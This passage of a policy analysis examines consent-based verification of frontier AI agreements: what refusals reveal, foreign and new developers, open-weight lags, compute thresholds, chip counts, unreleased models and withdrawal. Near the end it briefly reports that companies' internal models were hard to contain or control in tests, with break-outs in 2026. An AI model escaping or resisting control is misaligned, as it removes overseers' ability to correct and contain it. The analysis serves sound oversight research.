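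xAI, which signed only the safety chapter, is a more telling comparison. Meta had complained in a 2024 letter that inconsistent decisions by European regulators left it unsure what data it could use to train its models. That worry bears mainly on the copyright and transparency chapters, so a company with no other objection could have signed only the safety chapter, as xAI did. Meta may have thought that the safety chapter also went beyond the law, but Jackson's account of Kaplan's statement does not identify the measures he meant. A verifier worried about dangerous models would want to ask about the safety chapter in particular.

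A firm's reasons for refusing can also become less convincing over time. In spring 2024, Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, told Politico that AI companies could not jump through hoops in every jurisdiction and that Meta's principal relationship was with the US AI Safety Institute. This was a reasonable argument against British tests, and Meta was not unusual, since OpenAI and Anthropic had not yet given the British institute early access either. But by June 2026 Meta had still not signed an agreement with the American institute's successor, CAISI. Meta may have cooperated less formally, but a wish to avoid duplicate tests in other countries could not explain why it had no agreement with the American body.

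### What a verifier may fairly do

A verifier may always decline to certify a firm that refuses inspection. The verifier does not need to infer anything about the firm's intentions, because a certificate means that inspectors checked the firm.

Treating the firm as a suspect does require an inference, and how strong it should be depends on what the verifier plans to do. Let p be the probability that the refuser is a violator, G the good done by acting against a real violator, and H the harm done by acting against an innocent firm. Acting is worthwhile on average if

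p × G > (1 − p) × H, or p > H / (G + H)

Asking a firm to explain its refusal does little harm if the firm is innocent. If the benefit of questioning a violator (G) is 10 and the harm of questioning an innocent firm (H) is 1, questions are justified when the probability that the firm is a violator is above 9%. Banning an innocent firm from government contracts could do great harm. If G is 10 and H is 90 for a ban, the probability must exceed 90%. In the example where one firm in ten is a violator, the probabilities of 25% and 83% both justify questions but not a ban. If one firm in a hundred is a violator and 30% of compliant firms refuse, a refusal does not justify questions either.

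US courts similarly distinguish between criminal and civil cases. A jury in a criminal trial may not hold a defendant's silence against him, but in *Baxter v. Palmigiano* (1976) the Supreme Court allowed a person's silence in response to other evidence to be held against him in civil cases.

Nuclear inspectors have followed much the same principle. In 1992, samples from North Korea's nuclear site at Yongbyon did not match the country's account of the plutonium it had produced. The International Atomic Energy Agency asked to visit two undeclared sites nearby, and North Korea refused. In April 1993 the agency's board reported the country to the UN Security Council. Inspectors found no such discrepancy in Brazil, so they negotiated over its hidden centrifuges. North Korea had also accepted a duty to allow inspections, unlike a firm in a consent-based scheme.

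Negotiation is useful even if it fails. If a firm says it fears for its secrets, the verifier can offer an inspection that protects them. Compliant firms with that worry should mostly accept, so a second refusal is stronger evidence of a violation than the first. Suppose a first refusal raises the probability that a firm is a violator to 25%. If 90% of the violators that refused the first offer also refuse the second, but only 20% of the compliant firms that refused the first do, the probability rises to 60%. A second refusal is much weaker evidence if the new offer doesn't address the firm's actual complaint, since even a compliant firm would refuse again for the same reason.

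To make any of these judgements, people need to know who has refused. An article on voluntary disclosure on VoxEU, an economic policy website, urges policymakers to help customers "understand the sound of silence". The operators of an AI scheme could do this by publishing the name of every firm they invited, the access they requested, and any reason the firm gave for declining. The public learned of Mythos 5.1's missing test from newspapers, and of the White House's request only when officials spoke to Politico. A published record would also show how often firms refuse, though it could not show which of them were violators.

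## How do foreign firms and new entrants change the picture?

A verifier who draws conclusions from a refusal assumes that the firm chose to refuse, but a foreign firm's government may have made that choice. Other firms are absent because nobody invited them. They were founded after the scheme began, or were too small to matter at the time. All these firms can break the rules as easily as a firm that chose to refuse, but a verifier learns much less from their absence.

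### When a government decides for the firm

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, the US regulator of company auditors, has had this problem for most of its existence. Since 2002, it has had a legal duty to inspect the auditors of companies listed on US stock exchanges, wherever those auditors work. For more than a decade, the Chinese authorities did not let it fully inspect auditors in mainland China and Hong Kong, citing state secrets and national security. The Chinese affiliates of KPMG and PwC could not have agreed to inspections on their own.

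In 2020, Congress passed a law that would eventually remove Chinese companies from American exchanges if the inspections stayed blocked. The two governments reached an agreement in August 2022, and that autumn inspectors found serious deficiencies in seven of the eight audits they reviewed from two firms. The board's chair said such results were not unusual when a country opened to inspection for the first time. The auditors had not chosen to avoid inspection, yet their work was poor, perhaps partly because no American inspector had ever checked it.

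China's Data Security Law of 2021 requires companies to get official approval before giving data stored in China to a foreign court or law-enforcement body. A foreign AI verifier might not be either of these, but a Chinese developer would be rash to give its training logs to part of the US Commerce Department without asking Beijing first. The White House intervened in a similar way when it asked American developers to delay British tests.

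An order like this removes selection within the country that issues it. In the ten-firm example, suppose the firms with violation propensities of 0.10, 0.20, 0.30 and 0.40 come from a country that forbids foreign inspection. At d = 0.8, the order keeps out two firms that would have joined, leaving three participants, all from other countries. Inspectors then catch an expected 0.36 violations instead of 0.60.

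If the same government ordered all four firms to accept inspection, the scheme would have seven members and an expected catch of 1.16, almost twice the expected catch when every firm decides for itself. In countries with several developers, one government's consent could therefore raise the expected catch more than the consent of a few willing firms.

A state that runs a forbidden project can also order its firms to cooperate with inspectors and then hide the work, so such an order gives little assurance. In January 1991, British and American specialists visited laboratories of Biopreparat, a nominally civilian Soviet organisation that developed biological weapons. Ken Alibek, then a senior manager there, later described how staff had removed equipment and prepared cover stories beforehand. The visitors still left convinced that the work was military, because some of the facilities made no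 sense for civilian research. Inspectors of AI firms might find such deception harder to detect, since a data centre looks much the same whatever its chips are computing.

### What Chinese developers have accepted at home

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek and Huawei, signed a set of AI safety commitments published by the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, an industry body with close links to the government. They promised to set up safety teams, test their models for weaknesses, protect data and infrastructure, and be more open about risks. The text resembles the commitments made in Seoul seven months earlier, but it does not commit companies to naming the risks they would consider intolerable, and foreign verifiers have no right to check whether the companies keep their promises.

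A few Chinese developers also signed the Seoul commitments. Zhipu, now called Z.ai, was one of the first 16 companies, and MiniMax and 01.AI joined later. None of the three was among the twelve companies that METR listed in 2025 as having published a safety policy.

The Chinese state's own rules are stricter and do not depend on consent. Since August 2023, if a generative AI service offered to the Chinese public could influence public opinion, the provider has had to assess the service's security and file it with the authorities. A 2024 technical standard calls for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and sets pass marks for the answers. By the end of 2024, the national internet regulator had registered 302 services.

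These rules give China a backstop, but mainly against other dangers. The standard deals largely with illegal or politically sensitive content, discrimination, and violations of privacy and intellectual property. The 2023 rules also exempt models that a company doesn't offer to the public in China, so they would not cover a secret training run. The results go to Chinese regulators, and a foreign verifier sees little more than the names of the registered services.

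A Chinese developer may be used to inspection. If it turns down a foreign inspector, it may object only to that inspector, or it may not have permission to let one in.

### What outsiders can examine without consent

CAISI tests American models by agreement, but it can test many Chinese models without one because most leading Chinese developers publish their models' weights, which anyone can download and run. It has evaluated models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai. In April 2026 it evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro and found it about eight months behind the leading American models (Digital Watch, *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*).

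The test of Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July 2026 illustrates what outsiders can and cannot do. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) four days before Moonshot's self-imposed deadline for releasing the weights. On a benchmark of 41 known flaws in the software that runs code in the Chrome browser, K3 never gained full control of the target, whereas the most capable models did so in 20 cases on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 finished all 32 steps in one of ten attempts and averaged 17 steps, compared with an average of 28.5 for the best American models.

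The testers had to use the service as Moonshot ran it, and they explain that its hosting arrangements limited which tests they could run. Their estimate of K3's overall hacking ability therefore rests on a single benchmark and is less certain than their estimates for other models. They tested the closed American models with safeguards switched off, which requires the developer's help. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks, so leaving them on probably mattered little. Without the developer's help, testers would underestimate the hacking ability of a model that refused more often.

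Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, gave outsiders more to examine. It came out on 23 October, and Franzen (2026) reported in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* that the weights would follow on 4 November. Maier (2026) points out in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that nobody outside the company could check its figures for those twelve days.

One of Moonshot's claims was about safety. It said that removing hacking material from the training data lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, though K3 had scored only 33% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). Outsiders can check the 81% by testing the released weights, but not the 90.5%, because Moonshot never released that version. They also cannot see what it removed from the data.

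Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max in mid-November. It has published the weights of many smaller Qwen models, but Bloomberg reported that it kept Qwen4-Max's weights private. The table compares what a verifier can learn about models with published and private weights without the developer's consent.

| Question | Published weights (Kimi K3.1 Pro) | Public service only (Qwen4-Max) | Unreleased model |
|---|---|---|---|
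| What can the model do? | Testers can find out, even with the safeguards removed | Testers can partly find out, but the model may refuse | Unknown |
| Do testers have the right model? | Yes, for the published version | Uncertain, because the company controls what it runs | No access |
| How much computation did training take? | Unknown, though the model's size is a clue | Unknown | Unknown |
| What data did the developer use? | Only what it discloses | Only what it discloses | Unknown |
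| Where are the developer's chips? | Only what it discloses | Only what it discloses | Unknown |

If a developer publishes a model's weights, a verifier can check a capability ban without the developer's consent, but only after publication, when nobody can recall the copies. CAISI's agreements with American firms allow tests before release.

A cap on computation is much harder to check from outside. Moonshot described K3.1 Pro as K3 with much more training that rewards good answers. A cap would have to count that extra computation, which is not visible in the weights. The company's account of its hardware is also incomplete. Tom's Hardware's *China's 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3 beats Claude Fable 5* describes disclosures that point to Nvidia chips made for export and a second supplier that Moonshot did not name.

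### How far behind are the firms outside?

Firms outside a scheme are now months behind its members. Their absence would matter less if they were years behind, because members would reach a dangerous capability first.

The clearest recent measurement is Raschka's (2026) *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, which compares models on one index of capability from 2024 to 3 December 2026. For each major open-weight model, it counts back from the day the weights became public to the first day a publicly available closed model reached the same score.

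| Open-weight model | Developer | Days behind at release |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | 64 |
| Ergo | Amazon | 175 |

By 3 December, K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, because no open-weight model had overtaken it. Amazon signed both the Seoul commitments and the European code, but when it released Ergo on 1 December it was further behind than Moonshot, which signed neither.

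Other estimates of the lag are longer. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts it at about four and a half months, judged by the length of the tasks models can complete. Barry, of the research group Epoch AI, which tracks AI development, found in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that the best open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, matched the hacking skills of closed models from six or seven months earlier. That figure matters more than a general index to a verifier worried about cyberattacks. All these estimates compare public models, and Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private.

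*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), uses the lag to argue that a partial halt would not last. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the two countries stopped together without enforcing the halt elsewhere, the next developer would probably need a couple of years to catch up. Raschka's figures suggest that the six-month gap has since shrunk to two or three months.

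This assumes that the trailing firms would keep up their pace after the leaders stopped, which is doubtful. Some of their progress may come from distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a stronger one. The safety framework that xAI (2026) published in June describes the method as highly effective at reproducing advanced capabilities with far less computation. If the leaders stopped, the followers would have no better model to copy and might slow down as well. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* raises distillation as a possible reason for K3's weak results on hacking. That would make sense if the stronger models refused to demonstrate attacks, because their answers would then contain no attacks to learn from.

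Nobody outside Moonshot knows how much of its progress depends on copying. If most of it does, members could lengthen the lag by guarding their models' outputs, and a scheme that covered only the leaders would work for longer. If most of it comes from Moonshot's own research, the scheme would have a few months before a non-member reached the same capability.

### Where do new developers come from?

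The 20 Seoul signatories do not include two companies that emerged after the summit. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, co-founded Safe Superintelligence in June 2024, a month after the summit. Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, announced Thinking Machines Lab in February 2025. Each company raised billions of dollars within about a year.

Sutskever's company is particularly hard to verify. At its launch, it said it would build nothing else until it had a safe superintelligence. With no public service or published weights, it gives outsiders nothing to test. It may be more careful than any signatory, but a verifier would need its consent to find out.

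Start-ups of this kind are fairly easy to notice because they have famous founders and raise a lot of money. A less prominent group could get a long way before anyone noticed. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an estimate that about half the new algorithms used in two well-known models each took fewer than eight top-end Nvidia chips, or the equivalent, to develop. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster that small. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a group that wants to compete with the leaders eventually needs far more chips and becomes easier to detect.

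Other firms start with a model that someone else built. According to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026), Chinese open-weight models held the top five places by weekly use in July on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can access hundreds of models. Users can download the Chinese models, customise them and run them on their own computers. A customer could modify K3.1 Pro to restore the hacking skills that Moonshot trimmed, at a tiny fraction of the cost of building the model.

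It is hard to decide when such a customer should count as a developer. The European Commission's guidelines treat a company that modifies a model as its provider if the modification used more than a third of the computation used to train the original. This threshold spares thousands of small firms, but a firm could probably remove a model's safeguards with much less computation.

The computation needed to reach a given level of performance is also falling, by half about every eight months according to *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024). At that rate, a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today will take 1.25 × 10²⁵ in two years. Some firms that could not afford the original run will be able to afford the later one, which will be well below a cap of 10²⁶.

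### Who crosses the computation thresholds?

Lawmakers use training computation to decide which developers to regulate. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risks if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and California's law on frontier developers starts at 10²⁶. By June 2025, Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above the lower threshold, but only a few seemed to be above the higher one. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that 103 to 306 models will exceed 10²⁵ by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 will exceed 10²⁶.

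These figures count models, and one company may have trained several. A reliable count of developers at the end of 2026 would need information that many companies no longer publish. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues found confident estimates for only some well-known models.

Their estimates show that a strong model can stay under both thresholds. Training DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, which is 40% of the EU's threshold and 4% of California's. By Raschka's measure, it was 130 days behind the leaders when it came out. The same group therefore proposes much lower thresholds, with a ban above 10²⁴ operations and compulsory monitoring above 10²².

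A lower threshold would catch more followers but also bring in many more firms. A scheme that asked for consent above 10²⁶ might need to approach only a handful of companies, each with lawyers and safety staff. At 10²⁴ it would be dealing with university groups and start-ups, and would have to identify them before inviting them.

### Are newcomers riskier, or only harder to see?

There are good reasons to expect newcomers to take more risks. A firm that is behind gains more from a shortcut than one that is ahead, and it has less reputation to lose. It may also have fewer people working on safety.

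The record of xAI, which Elon Musk founded in 2023, gives this some support. In July 2025, Fortune reported that the company had released Grok 4 without the safety report its rivals normally publish (Nolan, 2025). According to *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model* (Drew), the company adopted a safety policy weeks later and then broke it by releasing a coding model. But xAI had signed the Seoul commitments, so this newcomer was inside the scheme.

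The evidence on Chinese developers is mixed. K3's safeguards did not block attempts to develop cyberattacks, and CAISI found security shortcomings in DeepSeek's models in 2025. But three months after the K3 test, Moonshot deliberately made K3.1 Pro worse at hacking before releasing the weights, although no foreign agreement required it to. It may have wanted to protect its reputation or avoid trouble with governments, and neither reason depends on membership.

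Public knowledge of these firms also depends on who tested them. Anyone can repeat an experiment on a published Chinese model, and CAISI has publicised the faults it found in several. Much of what CAISI learns about American models under its agreements stays with the government and the developer. A reader of published tests might conclude that Chinese models are more dangerous, when part of the apparent difference is that more of their test results are public.

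Small firms may stay out because of the cost. Suppose an audit costs a firm $2 million regardless of its size, and membership is worth 0.1% of its annual revenue. A company with revenue of $10 billion gains $10 million from joining, so it joins unless it has a lot to fear from the inspectors. A company with revenue of $50 million gains only $50,000, so it would stay out even if it had never broken a rule and never would. The same is true of any firm with revenue below $2 billion, so a verifier can't infer anything about such a firm's intentions from its decision to stay out.

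The European code is a partial test of this. Firms can still join by emailing a form, and the European Commission's list of signatories includes several small firms, such as Pleias and LINAGORA in France. Most of them build models too small for the safety chapter to apply, so they committed only to documentation and a copyright policy. Small firms will evidently join a scheme that requires little of them, but there is no comparable evidence that they would pay for visits to their data centres.

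I would expect cost to explain most absences among small firms and secrecy or government orders to explain more of them among large ones.

### When a member changes hands

A firm can also leave a scheme without refusing anything, if another company buys it. The best current example is xAI, which SpaceX announced it was buying in February 2026, as Fox Business' *SpaceX acquires xAI in record-setting deal valued at over $1T* reported. xAI made its Seoul and European pledges before the sale and its agreement with CAISI afterwards.

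The company behind Grok has since changed names repeatedly. The June safety framework is in the name of xAI LLC. A footnote in SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026), dated 14 July, describes SpaceXAI as a trading name of that company. In August, SpaceXAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026), written for the European market, listed the provider as SpaceXAI LLC. By October, the same LLC was trading as SpaceXSI, according to SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026). The Commission's list of signatories still has "xAI", while the White House lists SpaceX as the party to its accord.

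Most of this may be rebranding. A company that changes its name or its shareholders normally keeps its contracts, and the June framework still follows the European safety chapter and borrows its terms. In this case the pledge seems to have stayed in place after the sale.

The agreement's scope is less clear. Grok 4.5 was the first model released after the business went public and bought Cursor, a maker of AI coding tools, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). A promise xAI made in 2024 might or might not extend to models that Cursor trains, or to data centres that belong to another part of SpaceX. If the agreement binds only the company that signed it, the new owner could move a training run to a different subsidiary without breaking the promise.

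A sale can also change how risky a firm is. The new owner may have different ambitions, and inspectors' past findings describe the firm under its old management. Because verification depends on consent, the new owner can let an agreement lapse, which attracts less attention than a public refusal. The Seoul commitments, which nobody can enforce, would be even easier to drop.

A company can remain after most of its staff leave. In March 2024, Microsoft hired two of Inflection AI's founders and most of its staff, and paid to license its models. Two months later Inflection signed the Seoul commitments, and it is still listed as a signatory. Microsoft signed too, so the researchers who had moved there still worked for a signatory. If they had left for a new start-up instead, they would have taken the same skills to a company that had made no commitments.

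## Can near-universal uptake close the gap?

Most of the small firms outside a scheme could not afford the most dangerous work. If only a few companies can pay for the largest training runs, a scheme that those companies join might cover most of the danger, even if thousands of other firms never join. This argument is strongest for a high cap on computation, because exceeding the cap is expensive.

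### What a forbidden run would cost

Suppose an agreement forbids training runs of 10²⁷ operations or more, ten times the level at which California's law on frontier developers begins. Chips in a large run spend much of their time waiting for data, so assume that each completes 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. The smallest forbidden run then takes

10²⁷ / (5 × 10¹⁴) = 2 × 10¹² chip-seconds.

A developer that spread the work over 100 days (8.64 million seconds) would need about 230,000 chips.

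That speed is about what a developer could expect from Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, an H100 cost $34,000 in 2022, so 230,000 of them would have cost nearly $8 billion. Renting is cheaper for a single run. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre and part of a second site. Colossus 1 has the computing power of about 300,000 H100s. At that price, renting for 100 days would cost about $4 billion.

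Few companies spend on this scale, and five companies own most of the chips. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, by Epoch AI's count. Google alone had about a quarter, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026).

The leading developers are also growing faster than the rest of the industry. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20% of the chips running at the end of 2025. If two companies started with 20% and quadrupled their computing power every year while the world's total tripled, they would have about 80% within five years. Epoch AI calls this illustration naive and doubts that spending can keep rising so fast. Scher and Thiergart point out that concentration helps verification because fewer governments have to take part. It should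 also reduce the number of companies that have to take part.

### Uptake, scope and time

Uptake measures only how many firms join, but a verifier also needs to know how much of each firm inspectors can see, and for how long.

In the ten-firm example, suppose that nine firms join and only the riskiest stays out. The members account for 2.25 of the 2.75 expected violations, or 82%. Suppose also that each member shows inspectors 80% of its relevant work, and that inspectors have access 90% of the time. If violations happened evenly across all this work and time, the share within the inspectors' view would be

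0.82 × 0.80 × 0.90 = 59%.

Inspectors who catch 80% of the violations within their view would therefore catch 47% of all violations. Compulsory inspection of the same quality, with full access, would catch 80%. Inspectors relying on consent would miss more than half of all violations, even though each of the three figures looks high by itself.

Even 59% is too high for deliberate violations, because they will not be spread evenly. A firm that breaks a rule on purpose will prefer to do it where and when inspectors are not looking.

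### How much one absent firm matters

The firm that stays out is the riskiest of the ten, so it accounts for 18% of expected violations, compared with an average of 10% if the absent firm were chosen at random.

The gap is wider if one firm is much riskier than the others. Suppose nine firms each have a violation propensity of 0.02 and the tenth has a propensity of 0.50. If only the tenth stays out, uptake is still 90%, but 74% of expected violations happen outside the scheme.

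Whether this is acceptable depends on how much harm a single violation does. Covering 82% of violations would be a success if they were, for example, badly documented safety tests, because each one that inspectors find can be fixed. But a single forbidden training run may be enough to produce the model that the agreement was meant to prevent. Even with nine clean members, the absent firm in the original example still has a 50% chance of breaking the rules in each period and a 94% chance of doing so at least once in four periods.

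### How much computing power lies outside

For a cap on computation, the number of firms matters less than the number of chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* counts chips in H100-equivalents, so a chip that can do 2.3 times as many operations a second as an H100 counts as 2.3. This measures theoretical speed, so the comparisons below are approximate.

By the end of 2025, chip makers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents. Data centres take time to install new chips, and Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million were running if the delay was three months, or 12 million if it was six. The example run would need 1.2% of the chips sold, or 1.4% of the 16 million running.

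Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much of this the five largest developers were using in December 2025. The middle estimates were 1.74 million for OpenAI, 1.58 million for Google DeepMind, 1.19 million for Anthropic, 1.0 million for Meta's AI laboratory and 615,000 for SpaceXAI, or about 6.1 million in total. The table shows how many example runs various groups of chips could have supported at once if their owners had stopped all other work. The groups overlap, so the rows cannot be summed.

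| Chips at the end of 2025 | H100-equivalents | Complete example runs at once |
|---|---|---|
| All chips sold | 20 million | 86 |
| Chips running, assuming a three-month delay | 16 million | 69 |
| Chips that the five largest developers used | 6.1 million | 26 |
| Chips that the five largest owners did not own | 5.8 million | 25 |
| Chips that Chinese companies bought legally | 1 million | 4 |
| Chips smuggled into China, middle estimate | 660,000 | 2 |
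| Chips that SpaceXAI used | 615,000 | 2 |

If all five developers joined a scheme and showed inspectors every chip they used, the inspectors would see about 38% of the chips running. The other 10 million or so chips would be enough for more than 40 runs. A verifier would need to see 98.8% of the chips sold to be certain that the firms outside the scheme could not carry out even one run together.

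But certainty is a demanding standard. Many of the remaining chips are already used to serve customers, and they belong to many different companies. A firm outside the scheme would have to buy or rent 230,000 of them, or find partners who had them. The scheme's safety therefore depends on the largest number of chips that any one outsider, or a group working together, could obtain. If that number were 100,000, the scheme would be fairly safe even with millions of chips outside it.

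But some possible outsiders have more than that. Each of the five developers on Epoch AI's list had enough chips for at least two runs, so a scheme that lost any one of them would have a serious gap. Microsoft and Amazon also have their own AI laboratories, which Epoch AI thinks may use a lot of computing power, though it does not know how much.

Smuggled chips are particularly hard to cover because no company openly reports owning them. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025. Even the lowest figure is enough for one training run, though a single buyer is unlikely to hold them all. A scheme that every firm in one country joined would also miss chips abroad. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, 72% of AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China.

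Outsiders cannot easily fill these gaps by looking for data centres. Epoch AI maps many of the largest ones, but according to its *AI Chip Owners*, the map covers only a minority of the world's computing power.

The stock also roughly tripled in 2025, so buyers added about 13 million H100-equivalents that year. According to Epoch AI, quarterly sales of computing power have been growing by a factor of about 2.5 a year. At that pace, buyers would add another 33 million in 2026, bringing the total to about 53 million. The example run would then need only 0.4% of the stock. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom, which supplies Google's own AI chips, shipped 2 million H100-equivalents, enough for eight such runs.

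A scheme with constant coverage therefore weakens over time. If 29% of chips were outside it at the end of both years, the number of runs they could supply would rise from 25 to about 66. To keep the number at 25, the scheme would have to cut the share outside to about 11% in one year.

### Rules that take less computation to break

A lower cap makes the problem much harder. At the same speed and over the same 100 days, an outsider needs a tenth as many chips each time the cap is cut tenfold.

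| Forbidden activity | Chips needed | Share of the 20 million sold |
|---|---|---|
| Training run of 10²⁷ operations | 230,000 | 1.2% |
| Training run of 10²⁶ operations (California's threshold) | 23,000 | 0.12% |
| Training run of 10²⁵ operations (the EU's threshold) | 2,300 | 0.012% |
| Training run of 10²⁴ operations | 230 | 0.0012% |
| Developing a new algorithm, in about half of the cases studied | Fewer than 8 | Less than 0.00004% |

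The last row concerns rules on research. Limiting computation would not be enough to stop AI from improving, because better algorithms let developers do more with the same chips. Scher therefore considers how governments might verify a ban on certain kinds of AI research. Thousands of universities and companies own eight good chips, so it is unrealistic to expect them all to sign.

Existing proposals for monitoring chips do not cover projects that small either. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* covers only projects that use thousands of chips for several months, which corresponds roughly to the 10²⁵ row. It leaves out smaller projects partly to protect confidential information and innovation. Near-universal uptake among large firms would suit such methods well, but only for rules that small projects cannot break.

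Researchers are another scarce input to AI research. Scher estimates that probably thousands or tens of thousands of them matter for advancing the most capable AI. If nearly all of these researchers worked for members, inspectors could interview them and read their research plans.

This may not last. Scher expects AI systems to do a substantial share of AI research within several years, and software is much easier to copy and hide than a team of scientists. He also guesses that an agreement would cut frontier AI research effort to 1–10% of its earlier level, but he assumes that governments would make the research a crime. A voluntary scheme leaves it legal for everyone who hasn't signed. Researchers who object to the rules could move to a firm outside the scheme, and investors could follow them.

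### Models that stay inside the company

A firm that joins may still show inspectors only part of its work. Brundage and colleagues write that AI developers usually give outside assessors access through individual contracts, whose terms the public rarely sees. Developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of these assessments. A member could therefore offer its released models for testing and leave out its internal ones, and the public might not know.

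Released models account for only part of what a developer does with its chips. OpenAI split its computing power about equally in 2025 between serving customers and research and development, according to Epoch AI. By the December estimate, half of its chips would be about 870,000 H100-equivalents, enough for three example runs. In 2024, most of OpenAI's research computing went to experiments, not to the final training runs that produced its models. Other AI developers show the same pattern. An inspector who tested every model OpenAI released would learn little about most of this work.

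Unreleased models are also becoming more important. Axios' *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (24 November 2026) reports that both companies hold models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these have been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Many employees no longer believe their company's strongest models can be released safely. Some think the problem is fixable, while others want training to stop. Staff are also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

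OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it may slow down or hold back, and that keeping a model internal does not make the model safe.

Even if every developer joined, a scheme that tests only released models could find them all safe while the most dangerous models went untested. A company that refuses to release a dangerous model may be acting responsibly, but its decision also keeps the model away from inspectors. Because companies hold back the models they trust least, inspectors test a favourable sample of each firm's models, just as the members of a strict scheme are a favourable sample of the industry.

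A model kept internal can also do harm, since the 2026 break-outs happened during companies' own tests. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors examine a company's internal use, security and safety decisions, including how it makes them, as well as its products. They describe four levels of assurance. The lowest matches the best current practice, in which auditors rely heavily on information from the company. At the highest, auditors could rule out significant deception. The top two levels are not yet feasible, so even a member that opened everything it could today would have to be trusted on some points.

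CAISI's tests and the White House accord already cover more than released models, but CAISI can test only the models it receives, and the accord's auditors work for the companies they audit.

The boundary of a firm can also be hard to draw. Google owned about 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and about half of its AI computing power goes to its cloud business, which rents chips to other companies. Consent from Google DeepMind alone might cover less than half of Google's chips. Anthropic rents nearly all its chips from Amazon, Google and others, so its consent might not let an inspector into the buildings where its models run.

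Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the largest data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, reaching 300,000 H100-equivalents in June 2025. A single omitted site of that size could supply the whole example run. Because smaller sites can share a run, Scher and Thiergart conclude that verifiers may need to monitor even relatively small data centres.

### Members that leave or show less

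A firm might join when it has nothing to hide and leave when a violation becomes attractive. In the ten-firm example with strict inspection (d = 0.8), firms join if their violation propensity is below 0.275, so a firm at 0.15 would join. If it then discovered a training method that could put it far ahead of its rivals, its propensity might rise to 0.45, and it would do better to leave, with its record inside the scheme still clean.

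Annual figures would hide this. A firm that left only for the 100 days of the example run would still have been a member for 73% of the year. If there were ten firms and the other nine never left, average time coverage would be 97%.

Treaties usually require notice of withdrawal for this reason. Article X of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires three months' notice. North Korea gave notice in March 1993 and suspended its withdrawal in June, one day before it would have taken effect, after talks with the United States. In January 2003 it declared that only one day of the notice period remained, and it left the treaty. It tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. The notice period gave diplomats time to act in 1993 but did not stop North Korea from leaving in 2003, when it was determined to go.

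AI firms could move faster. If a firm gave 90 days' notice and started the example run the same day, the notice period would expire before the run finished, but inspectors would still be present for most of it. A firm that waited until the inspectors left would lose three months to its rivals. The notice period therefore helps, provided inspectors keep full access until it ends. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that an agreement could treat a refusal to cooperate as a violation in itself, as happens in nuclear non-proliferation. A member could then not stay in the scheme while quietly refusing inspectors access.

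Verifiers' information also goes out of date even when nobody withdraws. By Epoch AI's estimates, OpenAI had the equivalent of 386,000 H100s at the end of 2024 and 1.74 million a year later. Inspectors who counted every chip at the start of 2025 and never returned would have seen only 22% of the computing power the company had at the end of that year. Brundage and colleagues warn that audit findings can become misleading within days or weeks, as companies adjust their models and the software around them. They want findings to lapse automatically when the assumptions behind them no longer hold.

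Permanent inspectors would reduce this problem. Scher points out that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. But the commission does not need the utilities' consent, whereas an AI firm could withdraw its consent at any time.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

A firm can also remain a member while its staff tell outsiders less. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said an investigation found that they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information.

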